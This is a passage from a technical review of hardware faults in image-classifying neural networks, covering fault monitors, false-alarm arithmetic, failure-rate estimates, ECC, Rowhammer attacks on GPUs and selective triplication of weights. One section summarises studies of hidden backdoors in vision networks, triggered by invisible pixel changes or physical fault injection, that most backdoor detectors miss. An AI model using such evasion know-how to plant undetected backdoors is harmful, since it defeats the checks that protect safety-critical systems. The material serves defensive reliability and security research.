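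Accuracy depends strongly on the position of the flipped bit. It was 95% to 98% for exponent flips, 90% to 93% for sign flips and 70% to 75% for mantissa flips, though missing a mantissa flip usually does no harm. Because 23 of the 32 bits in FP32 belong to the mantissa, these figures imply an accuracy of about 79% for a random flip, well below the reported 91.3%. The false alarm rate rises from 2–3% for exponent flips to 10–15% for mantissa flips. A healthy network has no flipped bit, so its false alarm rate should not depend on the kind of flip unless the researchers tuned the detector separately for each kind.

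Two more details make the detection rates uncertain for a real chip. Rahaman and colleagues measured them with a large ensemble of classifiers in software, but the hardware overhead they report (less than 3% more energy, less than 4% more area and about 10% more running time) is for a much smaller network on the chip. The loss, one of the most informative statistics in their ranking, also normally requires the correct label, which a camera in operation doesn't have.

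BARE-AI can also repair weights without a clean copy, by resetting extreme values to the layer's average. After 20 deliberate flips, this raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 5.2% to 72.5%, compared with 75.3% before the attack. Reloading a clean copy would restore the original accuracy, so the repair is mainly useful when no clean copy is available.

The table brings the main figures together. The tests differ in their networks and faults, so it can't support a ranking.

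| Monitor | Faults in the test | Share found | False alarms on healthy runs | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range check, ResNet-50 | Random flips in weights | Over 99% of wrong answers | None in 1,000 images | Comparisons at every checkpoint |
| Three quantiles, ResNet-50 | Random flips and degraded images | 99.5% of wrong answers | Roughly 7% (estimate) | As little as 0.3% of running time |
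| Feature-map sums, ResNet-20 | Random flips in weights | 98.5% of wrong answers | Negligible | One sum per layer |
| BitShield, three networks | Deliberate flips in weights | 92% of attacks carried out | None at the default setting | 2.5% of running time |
| BARE-AI, one flip | Random flips in weights | 91.3% accuracy | 4.2% | About 10% of running time |

### Why most alarms would be false

Test results for detectors usually come from data in which faults are common. In operation they are rare, and even a small false alarm rate then produces far more false alarms than real ones. Let p be the share of runs that a fault corrupts, d the share of those that the detector finds, and f the false alarm rate on healthy runs. The share of alarms that are real is

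d × p / [d × p + f × (1 − p)]

Suppose a fault corrupts one inference in a million, and a detector finds 98% of these cases with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. In a million runs, it will raise on average 0.98 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so about one alarm in a thousand is real. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second would trigger a false alarm about every 33 seconds and a real one about every nine and a half hours.

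Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly change this. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million. Precision depends heavily on the mix of test cases. The quantile monitor's precision was 96.7% in testing, but if its false alarm rate is about 7%, only about one alarm in 70,000 would be real in this example.

A monitor that raises a thousand false alarms can still be useful for triggering reruns, though not emergency stops. Stopping the car every 33 seconds would be impractical, but rerunning one image in a thousand adds only 0.1% to the computation. The rerun also helps distinguish false alarms from transient faults. If the software gives identical results on healthy hardware, an unusual photograph produces exactly the same numbers twice, while a transient fault almost certainly doesn't recur.

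Weight faults persist, so they can cause a long series of alarms, which is much stronger evidence of a fault than a single alarm. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would happen once in a billion triples. But successive video frames are far from independent, and a strange scene can also cause a series of alarms, so it would be safer to wait for alarms from several different scenes.

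### Faults that someone causes on purpose

Attackers can choose faults that don't produce the signs a monitor checks for. When its signal was faint, the flipped-bit attack described earlier left the heatmap on the main object. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2024) report a similar result without any hardware fault in *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification*. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a particular trigger appears. Their trigger changes each pixel value by at most one step out of 255. The Grad-CAM maps of a ResNet-18 looked much the same with and without the trigger in all four groups of layers they examined.

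They attribute this to the subtle trigger, but the attack's structure is probably just as important. The hidden behaviour bypasses the convolutional layers, so the feature maps that Grad-CAM uses should change little. The comparison uses example pictures without similarity scores.

In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection in Embedded Neural Networks*, Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) used a hardware fault to trigger a backdoor. Someone must first plant the backdoor in the network, which then behaves normally until a physical disturbance changes one particular intermediate value. The input image contains no trace of the trigger. They tried four standard backdoor detectors on networks for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10.

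| Location of the trigger | Detectors that found it, digits | Detectors that found it, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| A pixel in the image | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| First convolutional layer | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Second convolutional layer | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Most of these detectors look for a trigger in the image, so they miss one that never appears there. Hommes and colleagues didn't test heatmaps or the value monitors described above. In an example they show, only one channel of the affected layer changes, so a sum over the whole layer might hardly change. Their own countermeasure runs the vulnerable operation twice with different random numbers and compares the results. In 500 attempts to cause a single fault in a memory-copying operation, it raised an alarm in 21.4%, and none of the faults succeeded. Protecting the multiplication this way takes about ten instructions instead of one.

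### Using maps after an alarm

A value monitor is a better alarm than an attention map. It does not need a fault-free map of the same photograph for comparison, it retains the size of the values, which normalisation removes from a heatmap, and it has a track record of detecting actual bit flips. A map-based alarm could monitor the map's peak before normalisation, but this would be a range check on one layer and would not use the map's location information.

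Attention maps become more useful after an alarm, because engineers can then run the saved photograph on a healthy machine to get the missing reference map. A transient fault may never recur, so the device has to save the feature maps from the last convolutional layer along with the photograph. For a ResNet-50, these feature maps take up about 0.4 megabytes per alarm, or 0.4 gigabytes for the thousand false alarms in the example.

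Comparing the two sets of feature maps can narrow down where the fault occurred. If they are identical but the answers differ, the fault came after the last convolutional layer. If only one channel differs, the fault probably hit a filter near the end of the network. A change in every channel suggests an earlier fault. Hu and colleagues similarly divided mistakes made on healthy hardware, using CLIP as the reference. They traced about 90% of errors on adversarial images, but only about 40% of ordinary misclassifications, to the convolutional part of the network, and the rest to the final layer. The heatmap shows which part of the picture the damaged values emphasised, which is hard to see in 2,048 separate feature maps.

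Attention maps are also useful in an offline audit, in which engineers regularly run a fixed set of photographs through a device and compare the results with stored ones. Comparing the numbers directly will reveal a lasting fault sooner than comparing maps, but the maps can help engineers judge how urgent the repair is. If a damaged network still gives the right labels but its maps for "pedestrian" now highlight the roadside, its answers may depend on the background and could be wrong on another street. Normal maps don't show that the device is safe, so the audit also has to check the labels and scores.

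## Estimating the failure rate and deciding what to protect

How much protection a network needs depends on how often faults would make it fail. Engineers usually give this rate in FIT (failures in time), the number of failures per billion hours of operation. For faults in stored weights, a rough estimate is the product of three numbers:

failure rate = upsets per megabit × exposed megabits × probability that a flip causes a failure

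The first number depends on the memory and its surroundings, and the second on the size of the network and its number format. The third comes from fault-injection experiments.

### A worked example for ResNet-50

A ResNet-50 has 25.6 million weights, which fill 819 megabits in FP32. Suppose the memory has no error correction and suffers 100 upsets per megabit in a billion hours (100 FIT per megabit), each of which flips one bit. Suppose also that only the top exponent bit is dangerous, which is one bit in 32. The estimate is then

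100 × 819 × 1/32 ≈ 2,560 FIT

That is one failure in about 390,000 hours, or 45 years of continuous operation. A single driver would probably never experience one, but a million cars each driven an hour a day would together have two or three failures every day.

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, sets much lower targets. At its strictest level, ASIL D, random hardware failures should violate a safety goal less than once in 100 million hours (10 FIT). The estimate is 256 times that target, which covers all the hardware behind the safety goal, not just the weight memory. The comparison isn't exact, because a wrong label for one video frame may not lead to a dangerous action. But a corrupted weight can affect many frames in a row, so this difference only partly reduces the concern.

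All the inputs except the size of the network are assumptions, and the result changes in proportion to each of them.

| Assumption changed | Estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 2,560 FIT |
| 1.8% of flips cause a failure, as Geissler and colleagues measured | 1,470 FIT |
| The memory suffers 1 upset per megabit instead of 100 | 26 FIT |
| INT8 weights, with 0.25% of flips causing a failure | 51 FIT |

The 1.8% is the chance that a flip changes the network's answer for one image. The network uses a corrupted weight on many images before the program reloads it, so the chance of at least one failure is higher. The 0.25% comes from Li and colleagues' INT8 results and may not hold for weights.

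The upset rate is the least certain input. It varies with the type of memory, the supply voltage and the altitude, and outsiders often can't look it up. Fernandes dos Santos, Cavagnero and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Deep Neural Network Reliability via Transient-Fault-Aware Design and Training*, call FIT rates business-sensitive and publish only relative values. With the other assumptions unchanged, meeting the 10 FIT target would require fewer than 0.4 upsets per megabit. The estimate also leaves out activations and arithmetic circuits, which need their own terms in the sum.

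### What error-correcting memory changes

ECC corrects a single flipped bit in each group, which typically holds 64 data bits, so a flip matters only if another bit in the same group also flips. Two unrelated upsets are very unlikely to hit the same group. If the program reloads the weights once a day, such pairs contribute less than 0.00001 FIT in the example. Most of the remaining risk comes from single events that flip several neighbouring bits at once.

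Suppose 1% of upsets flip two bits in a group and 0.01% flip three. These shares are invented for illustration. The double flips then occur at 819 FIT, and the memory detects but can't repair them. The triple flips occur at 8 FIT, and the memory may miss them or change the wrong bit when trying to correct them. At most about one in eight of these would alter a top exponent bit, so silent failures fall from 2,560 FIT to about 1.

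The drawback of ECC is 819 FIT of detected errors, each of which normally stops the program. Without ECC, the network would have tolerated about 94% of those double flips, because neither bit was a top exponent bit. Schmedding, Yang and colleagues (2024) say in *Aspis* that stopping is not advisable in a safety-critical system. They also cite a field study of DDR4, a common type of main memory, in which faults affecting several bits were as common as faults affecting one. The bits flipped by one fault don't always fall in the same group, but the assumed 1% could still be far too low.

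### Severe failures behind a good average

Accuracy averaged over images is a poor measure of how dangerous a fault is. If 1% of the test images for a traffic camera network show pedestrians, a fault that makes the network label every pedestrian as "background" would lower average accuracy by at most one percentage point.

Averaging over faults causes a similar problem. In tests by Schmedding and colleagues, about 2% of random double flips in ResNet-50's weights made the network misclassify nearly every image. If the other 98% did no harm, the average accuracy would fall from about 76.1% to 74.6%. A reader who saw only the average might think that each fault lowers accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points.

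The risk also varies greatly between images. In *Optimizing Selective Protection for CNN Resilience*, Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues flipped single bits in the INT8 activations of seven ImageNet networks. On average, fewer than 1% of the flips changed a correct answer. For images where ResNet-50's top two classes were less than one percentage point apart, the share was as high as 18%. A camera that often works in fog or darkness may produce many such images, and its failure rate would then be well above the rate measured on ordinary photographs.

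A failure-rate estimate is more informative if it gives results for each class separately, along with the share of faults that cause more than a set amount of damage.

### How fault-induced mistakes differ from ordinary ones

Even without hardware faults, ResNet-50 misclassifies about a quarter of ImageNet pictures, so it is reasonable to ask whether a few extra mistakes from faults matter. Laskar, Rahman and colleagues addressed this in 2022 by comparing the severity of the two kinds of mistake in *Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures between Algorithmic Inaccuracy and Transient Hardware Faults*.

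They divided the classes according to how a self-driving car should react to them. People, two-wheelers, four-wheelers and large outdoor objects were among the critical groups, while household objects and small animals were non-critical. A mistake counted as safety-critical if it moved a critical object into a different critical group or into the non-critical classes. Mistaking a boy for a flower was therefore critical, but mistaking a boy for a girl was harmless. Mistaking a flower for a boy was also not critical, since it would only make the car too cautious.

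The team then injected 3,000 single-bit flips into the layer outputs of each network, one per run. The table averages the results for 13 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 12 trained on ImageNet. The shares for ordinary mistakes were calculated from the ratios the paper reports.

| Dataset | Critical share of ordinary mistakes | Critical share of fault-induced mistakes | Ratio |
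|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | about 16% | 37% | 2.3 |
| ImageNet | about 6% | 26% | 4.1 |

Networks without faults tend to confuse things that look alike, such as a bus and a streetcar, but a bit flip can produce a huge value unrelated to the picture. The ImageNet result is close to what random answers would give. About 30% of the sampled pictures showed critical objects, so if a fault replaced the answer with a random class, a little under 30% of the mistakes would be critical.

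Laskar and colleagues conclude that safety-critical systems probably need protection from hardware faults. Their ratios only partly support this, because they measure how severe mistakes are and leave out how often faults cause them. In ResNet-50, about 1.7% of the injected flips changed the answer. If 26% of those changes were critical, one fault per run would cause a critical mistake in about 0.4% of runs. Critical mistakes that the network makes without a fault would affect about 1.6% of images, about four times as many. Real faults are also far rarer than one per run.

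A better argument for protection is that faults in weights persist. A badly corrupted weight may keep causing the same mistake in later video frames, whereas an ordinary mistake may disappear in the next frame, when the object appears at a slightly different angle. Laskar and colleagues tested only transient faults in layer outputs, so their experiment doesn't measure this effect.

### A hardened network in a neutron beam

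Like text-guided training, DieHardNet aims to lower the failure rate by making the network tolerate more errors. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues built it by modifying a 44-layer ResNet for small photographs. Like the team's 2022 design, it caps activations at 6 before normalising them. It also filters out NaN values. During training, the team injected errors into the output of a random convolutional layer for three-quarters of the images in each batch, because corrupting every image prevented the network from learning. They corrupted whole blocks of values because corrupting single values brought no benefit.

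On fault-free hardware, the changes lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 slightly, from 92.2% to 91.3%, and added no measurable running time. The team then tested the network by simulating faults in GPU instructions and by running it in a neutron beam, where 50 hours of exposure were equivalent to about 570,000 years of natural radiation. The table shows how many times less often faults changed DieHardNet's answer than the ordinary network's.

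| Test | Reduction in changed answers |
|---|---|
| Simulated faults, CIFAR-10 | 106 times |
| Simulated faults, CIFAR-100 | 5.9 times |
| Neutron beam, older graphics card without ECC | 3.5 times |
| Neutron beam, newer card, ECC off | 1.2 times |
| Neutron beam, newer card, ECC on | 2.7 times |

The reduction of up to 100 times in the paper's abstract comes from the first row, where changed answers fell from 10.65% to 0.10% of injections. With 2,000 injections, 0.10% is two failures, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30 to almost 900 times. The beam results are much more modest but more realistic, because neutrons can hit schedulers, caches and registers as well as the results of calculations.

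The failure-rate formula offers a plausible explanation for the smallest gain. The hardened network was less likely to fail after each error, but it had more errors. On the newer card, the NaN filter increased register use by 16%, and without ECC the added registers meant more exposed memory. Errors that left the answer unchanged became 35% more common.

DieHardNet reduced critical errors, compared with the ordinary network, by about 72% on the older card and 63% on the newer one with ECC. A table that compares it with other methods lists it as preventing 93.22% of critical errors, but that number is how much rarer critical errors were than tolerable ones within DieHardNet.

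In the beam tests, switching on ECC reduced tolerable errors by 58% in the ordinary network and 77% in DieHardNet, but crashes and hangs became 3.1 and 2.2 times as common. About three-quarters of those occurred because the memory detected a double flip that it couldn't repair. The beam was 2 centimetres wide and missed the card's main memory, so the experiment can't confirm or refute the 2,560 FIT estimate for stored weights.

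### GPUHammer and the manufacturer's remedy

The formula assumes that flips land at random, so the average rate doesn't apply when an attacker can choose their position. In the GPUHammer experiments, Lin and colleagues produced only eight flips in the memory of an Nvidia workstation card with ECC off, but one flip in the top exponent bit of an FP16 weight was enough to ruin a network's accuracy.

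In July 2025, Nvidia advised users to switch on system-level ECC, according to The Hacker News (2025). TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that the advice covered several generations of workstation and data-centre cards and the Jetson line of small embedded computers. ECC can slow these cards down and reduce their usable memory, and Lin and colleagues note that some cloud providers let customers turn it off.

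The advice worked for about a year. In 2026, the stronger GPUThor attack forced one workstation card to reset about every two hours even with ECC switched on, according to TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026). Each reset ended every program running on the card.

OSG's *NVIDIA GPUThor Rowhammer Security Guidance* (2026), a notice to research computing centres, summarises Nvidia's updated guidance. Nvidia still advises operators to enable ECC, but also to isolate the graphics card from the host computer's memory, watch for ECC errors and unexpected resets, and review who shares each card. The notice warns against treating ECC as a complete solution. ECC remains a good defence against accidental flips, since radiation is unlikely to flip three bits in one group.

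### Choosing which weights to triplicate

Where ECC is missing or too weak, software can keep extra copies of the weights. Triplication stores each weight three times and uses the value that at least two copies share, so it can repair any error confined to one copy. With only two copies, software can detect such an error but can't tell which copy is wrong.

Storing every weight three times adds 200% to the memory for weights, or about 204 megabytes for a ResNet-50 in FP32, which fits easily on a large graphics card. When Schmedding and colleagues compared all the copies of the convolutional weights before each batch of images, running time rose by 121% to 299%. (Their reported running times in hours imply a smaller increase for one network.) Storing the extra copies in a format designed for mostly empty tables reduced the increase to between 2% and 4%, but took 2.0 to 2.5 gigabytes of extra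 memory.

Selective triplication copies only the weights that seem to matter most. *Aspis* ranks them by the Taylor criterion, which earlier researchers developed for removing unnecessary parts of a network:

importance = (g × w)²

Here w is the weight and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to it. Setting the weight to zero would change the loss by roughly g × w. Squaring this product treats increases and decreases alike.

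To test the ranking, Schmedding and colleagues corrupted the 500 highest-ranked weights in each network, 1,000 random weights, and the 100 largest weights. The table gives the share of corrupted weights that made the network misclassify nearly all the images it had classified correctly.

| Network | Random weights | Largest weights | Highest Taylor scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 5.3% | 1% | 98% |
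| Inception v3 | 2.7% | 12% | 65.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 2.0% | 4% | 71.4% |

These differences are very large, but they don't fit the description of the faults. According to the paper, each fault flipped two random bits of a 32-bit weight. In 51% of such pairs, both bits belong to the mantissa, and the weight then changes by less than a factor of two. A single change that small should rarely ruin a network, so a 98% failure rate is hard to explain. The rates for random weights are more plausible, because a random pair includes the top exponent bit about 6% of the time. The faults in the highest-ranked weights may have been more severe than described, in which case the criterion's advantage is smaller than it appears in the table.

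With faults in random weights, protecting the top-ranked 1% of weights prevented between about 8% and 41% of the failures from double flips and added less than 2% to the running time. Protecting every weight prevented all of these failures. The team also corrupted the highest-ranked weights again with protection in place, and nothing failed. That result was certain in advance because the software had triplicated exactly those weights, so random faults are a fairer test.

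*Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* uses the same design but ranks weights by their layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) scores. It triplicates the top 1%. In an AlexNet that classified handwritten digits, accuracy fell by at most 2% at the tested error rates. When the researchers instead protected the 1% of weights with the largest values, accuracy fell below 30%.

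They also measured how much extra memory each method needed to keep the accuracy loss within 5% at a bit error rate of 10⁻⁴. Full triplication added 200%. Selection by size added 21% for AlexNet and 16% for VGG16, and selection by relevance added 1% for both. The last figure should probably be 2%, since triplicating 1% of the weights requires two extra copies of each, but that is still far below the others.

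It is less clear how well this protection would work against accidental flips. The published algorithm injects faults only into the weights it has just triplicated, but the description of the memory test mentions random faults. If the faults hit only protected weights, the result was again bound to be good.

### Importance is not vulnerability

Relevance and Taylor scores estimate how much a weight contributes to the network's answer. A bit flip usually changes the weight's value rather than removing its contribution, and the damage depends on how far the new value is from the old one.

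The LRP study tests a fault that nearly removes a weight. Its algorithm always flips the second-highest exponent bit, which is normally 1 in a small weight. Flipping it to 0 divides the weight by 2⁶⁴, which makes it nearly zero. A relevance score should predict the damage from such a fault well. It may not predict the damage from a flip in the top exponent bit, which can turn even an irrelevant weight into an enormous number.

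Two INT8 weights with a step of 0.01 illustrate the difference. Flipping the top bit always changes a weight by 1.28, so the last column approximates the damage as the gradient times 1.28.

| Weight | Gradient | Taylor importance | Approximate damage from a top-bit flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.0009 | 3.84 |

The Taylor criterion ranks the first weight higher, although a flip in the second would do about 30 times as much damage. It also gives no importance to a weight of exactly zero, even though that weight's top bit can still flip. For INT8, the gradient alone would probably be a better guide than the gradient times the weight, though gradients become unreliable for changes as large as a top-bit flip.

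The same distinction applies to the weights that attention-map methods give to feature maps. Ablation-CAM measures importance by removing feature maps, while Grad-CAM's gradients are closer to measuring the effect of adding an error. Both methods describe one class score for one image, so an engineer would have to combine many attention maps before using them to decide what to protect.

In FP32, the dangerous bit is the top exponent bit in every weight, which makes ranking the weights less useful. If each weight were equally likely to suffer a harmful flip, triplicating 1% of them would lower the estimate for ResNet-50 from 2,560 FIT to about 2,530. A simpler method is to protect the top exponent bit of every weight. Schmedding and colleagues report that the largest convolutional weight in their ResNet-50 has a magnitude of 0.988, and this bit is 0 for any number with a magnitude below 2.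 The software could therefore reset the bit to 0 whenever it reads a weight, without storing any copies.

The convolutional layers hold about 92% of the network's parameters. If the rest could be treated in the same way, the remaining bits would contribute only about 5 FIT, which is below the 10 FIT target. This estimate relies on the finding by Geissler and colleagues that the top exponent bit caused 99.8% of changed answers from weight faults. It also depends on the assumed upset rate and covers only the weights. INT8 has no such spare bit, so choosing the right weights matters more there.

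### Duplicating vulnerable feature maps

Copying weights doesn't protect against errors in arithmetic. Some manufacturers use full duplication, running every calculation twice. Mahmoud and colleagues give Tesla's self-driving chip as an example. They tried to detect nearly as many errors as full duplication does, with less computation, in INT8 networks, where range monitors work poorly.

Their method calculates a vulnerability for each feature map:

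vulnerability = probability that an error starts in the map × probability that it changes the answer

They take the first factor as the map's share of all the multiplications in the network, and estimate the second by injecting faults. Suppose one feature map uses 2% of the multiplications, and 0.5% of its errors change the answer. Another map uses 0.1% of the multiplications, and 5% of its errors change the answer. An error in the second map is ten times as likely to change the answer, but errors occur 20 times as often in the first, so the first is twice as vulnerable overall (0.01% compared with 0.005%).

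The team also tried six faster ways of ranking feature maps, based on their values, on gradients and on methods for shrinking networks. None agreed well enough with fault injection, which is direct evidence against treating a feature map's importance as a measure of its vulnerability. The team instead made fault injection faster by measuring the change in loss rather than counting changed answers. For ResNet-50, this reduced the injections needed per feature map from 3,584 to 384, which is still about 10 million injections across its 26,560 feature maps.

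To protect a feature map, the software adds a second copy of its filter, so the network computes the map twice. If the two results differ, the program can run the image again. On average, detecting 90% of the harmful errors this way required 62% more multiplications. SqueezeNet, a compact network in which a few feature maps account for most of the vulnerability, required only 29% more.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested rerunning the whole image when the top two classes have similar scores. This detected 90% of the harmful errors with 17% more multiplications on average (9% for ResNet-50). A fault that makes the wrong class win by a wide margin wouldn't trigger a rerun, and a rerun with a corrupted weight would repeat the wrong answer. Combining reruns with duplicated feature maps detected 99.78% of the harmful errors with an average overhead of 48% (about 21% for ResNet-50).

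| Method | What it repeats | Reported gain | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full triplication | All convolutional weights | Repaired all injected weight faults | 121–299% more time, or 2–4% with over 2 GB of extra memory |
| Taylor criterion | Top 1% of weights | 8–41% fewer failures from random double flips | Less than 2% more time |
| Relevance scores | Top 1% of weights | Accuracy loss kept within 5% | 1% more memory (2% by calculation) |
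| Full duplication | All calculations | Detects nearly all transient arithmetic errors | 100% more multiplications |
| Selected feature maps | Vulnerable filters | 90% of harmful errors detected | 62% more multiplications |
| Selected reruns | Images with close scores | 90% of harmful errors detected | 17% more multiplications |
| Feature maps and reruns | Both of these | 99.78% of harmful errors detected | 48% more multiplications |

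Running time can rise by a smaller percentage than the number of multiplications, because a GPU often has idle units that can do the extra work. On a small Nvidia computer, duplicating the filters increased the running time by 1.6% on average. That measurement doesn't include the reruns, so it understates how much time the combined method adds.

The choice of which feature maps to protect also seems fairly robust to the type of fault. In AlexNet, each map's share of the total vulnerability stayed almost the same whether the injected fault was a single flip, several flips or a random value, although the total varied by a factor of 2.5. An engineer who doesn't know exactly which faults to expect can therefore still choose which maps to duplicate, but can't predict the failure rate.

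Choosing a different network can make a larger difference than any of these methods. By the same measure of vulnerability, ResNet-50 was about 164 times less vulnerable than AlexNet on the same task, before any protection was added. The measure uses changes in loss, so it doesn't translate directly into FIT. ResNet-50 is also more accurate than AlexNet, so choosing it would reduce ordinary mistakes as well as those caused by faults.
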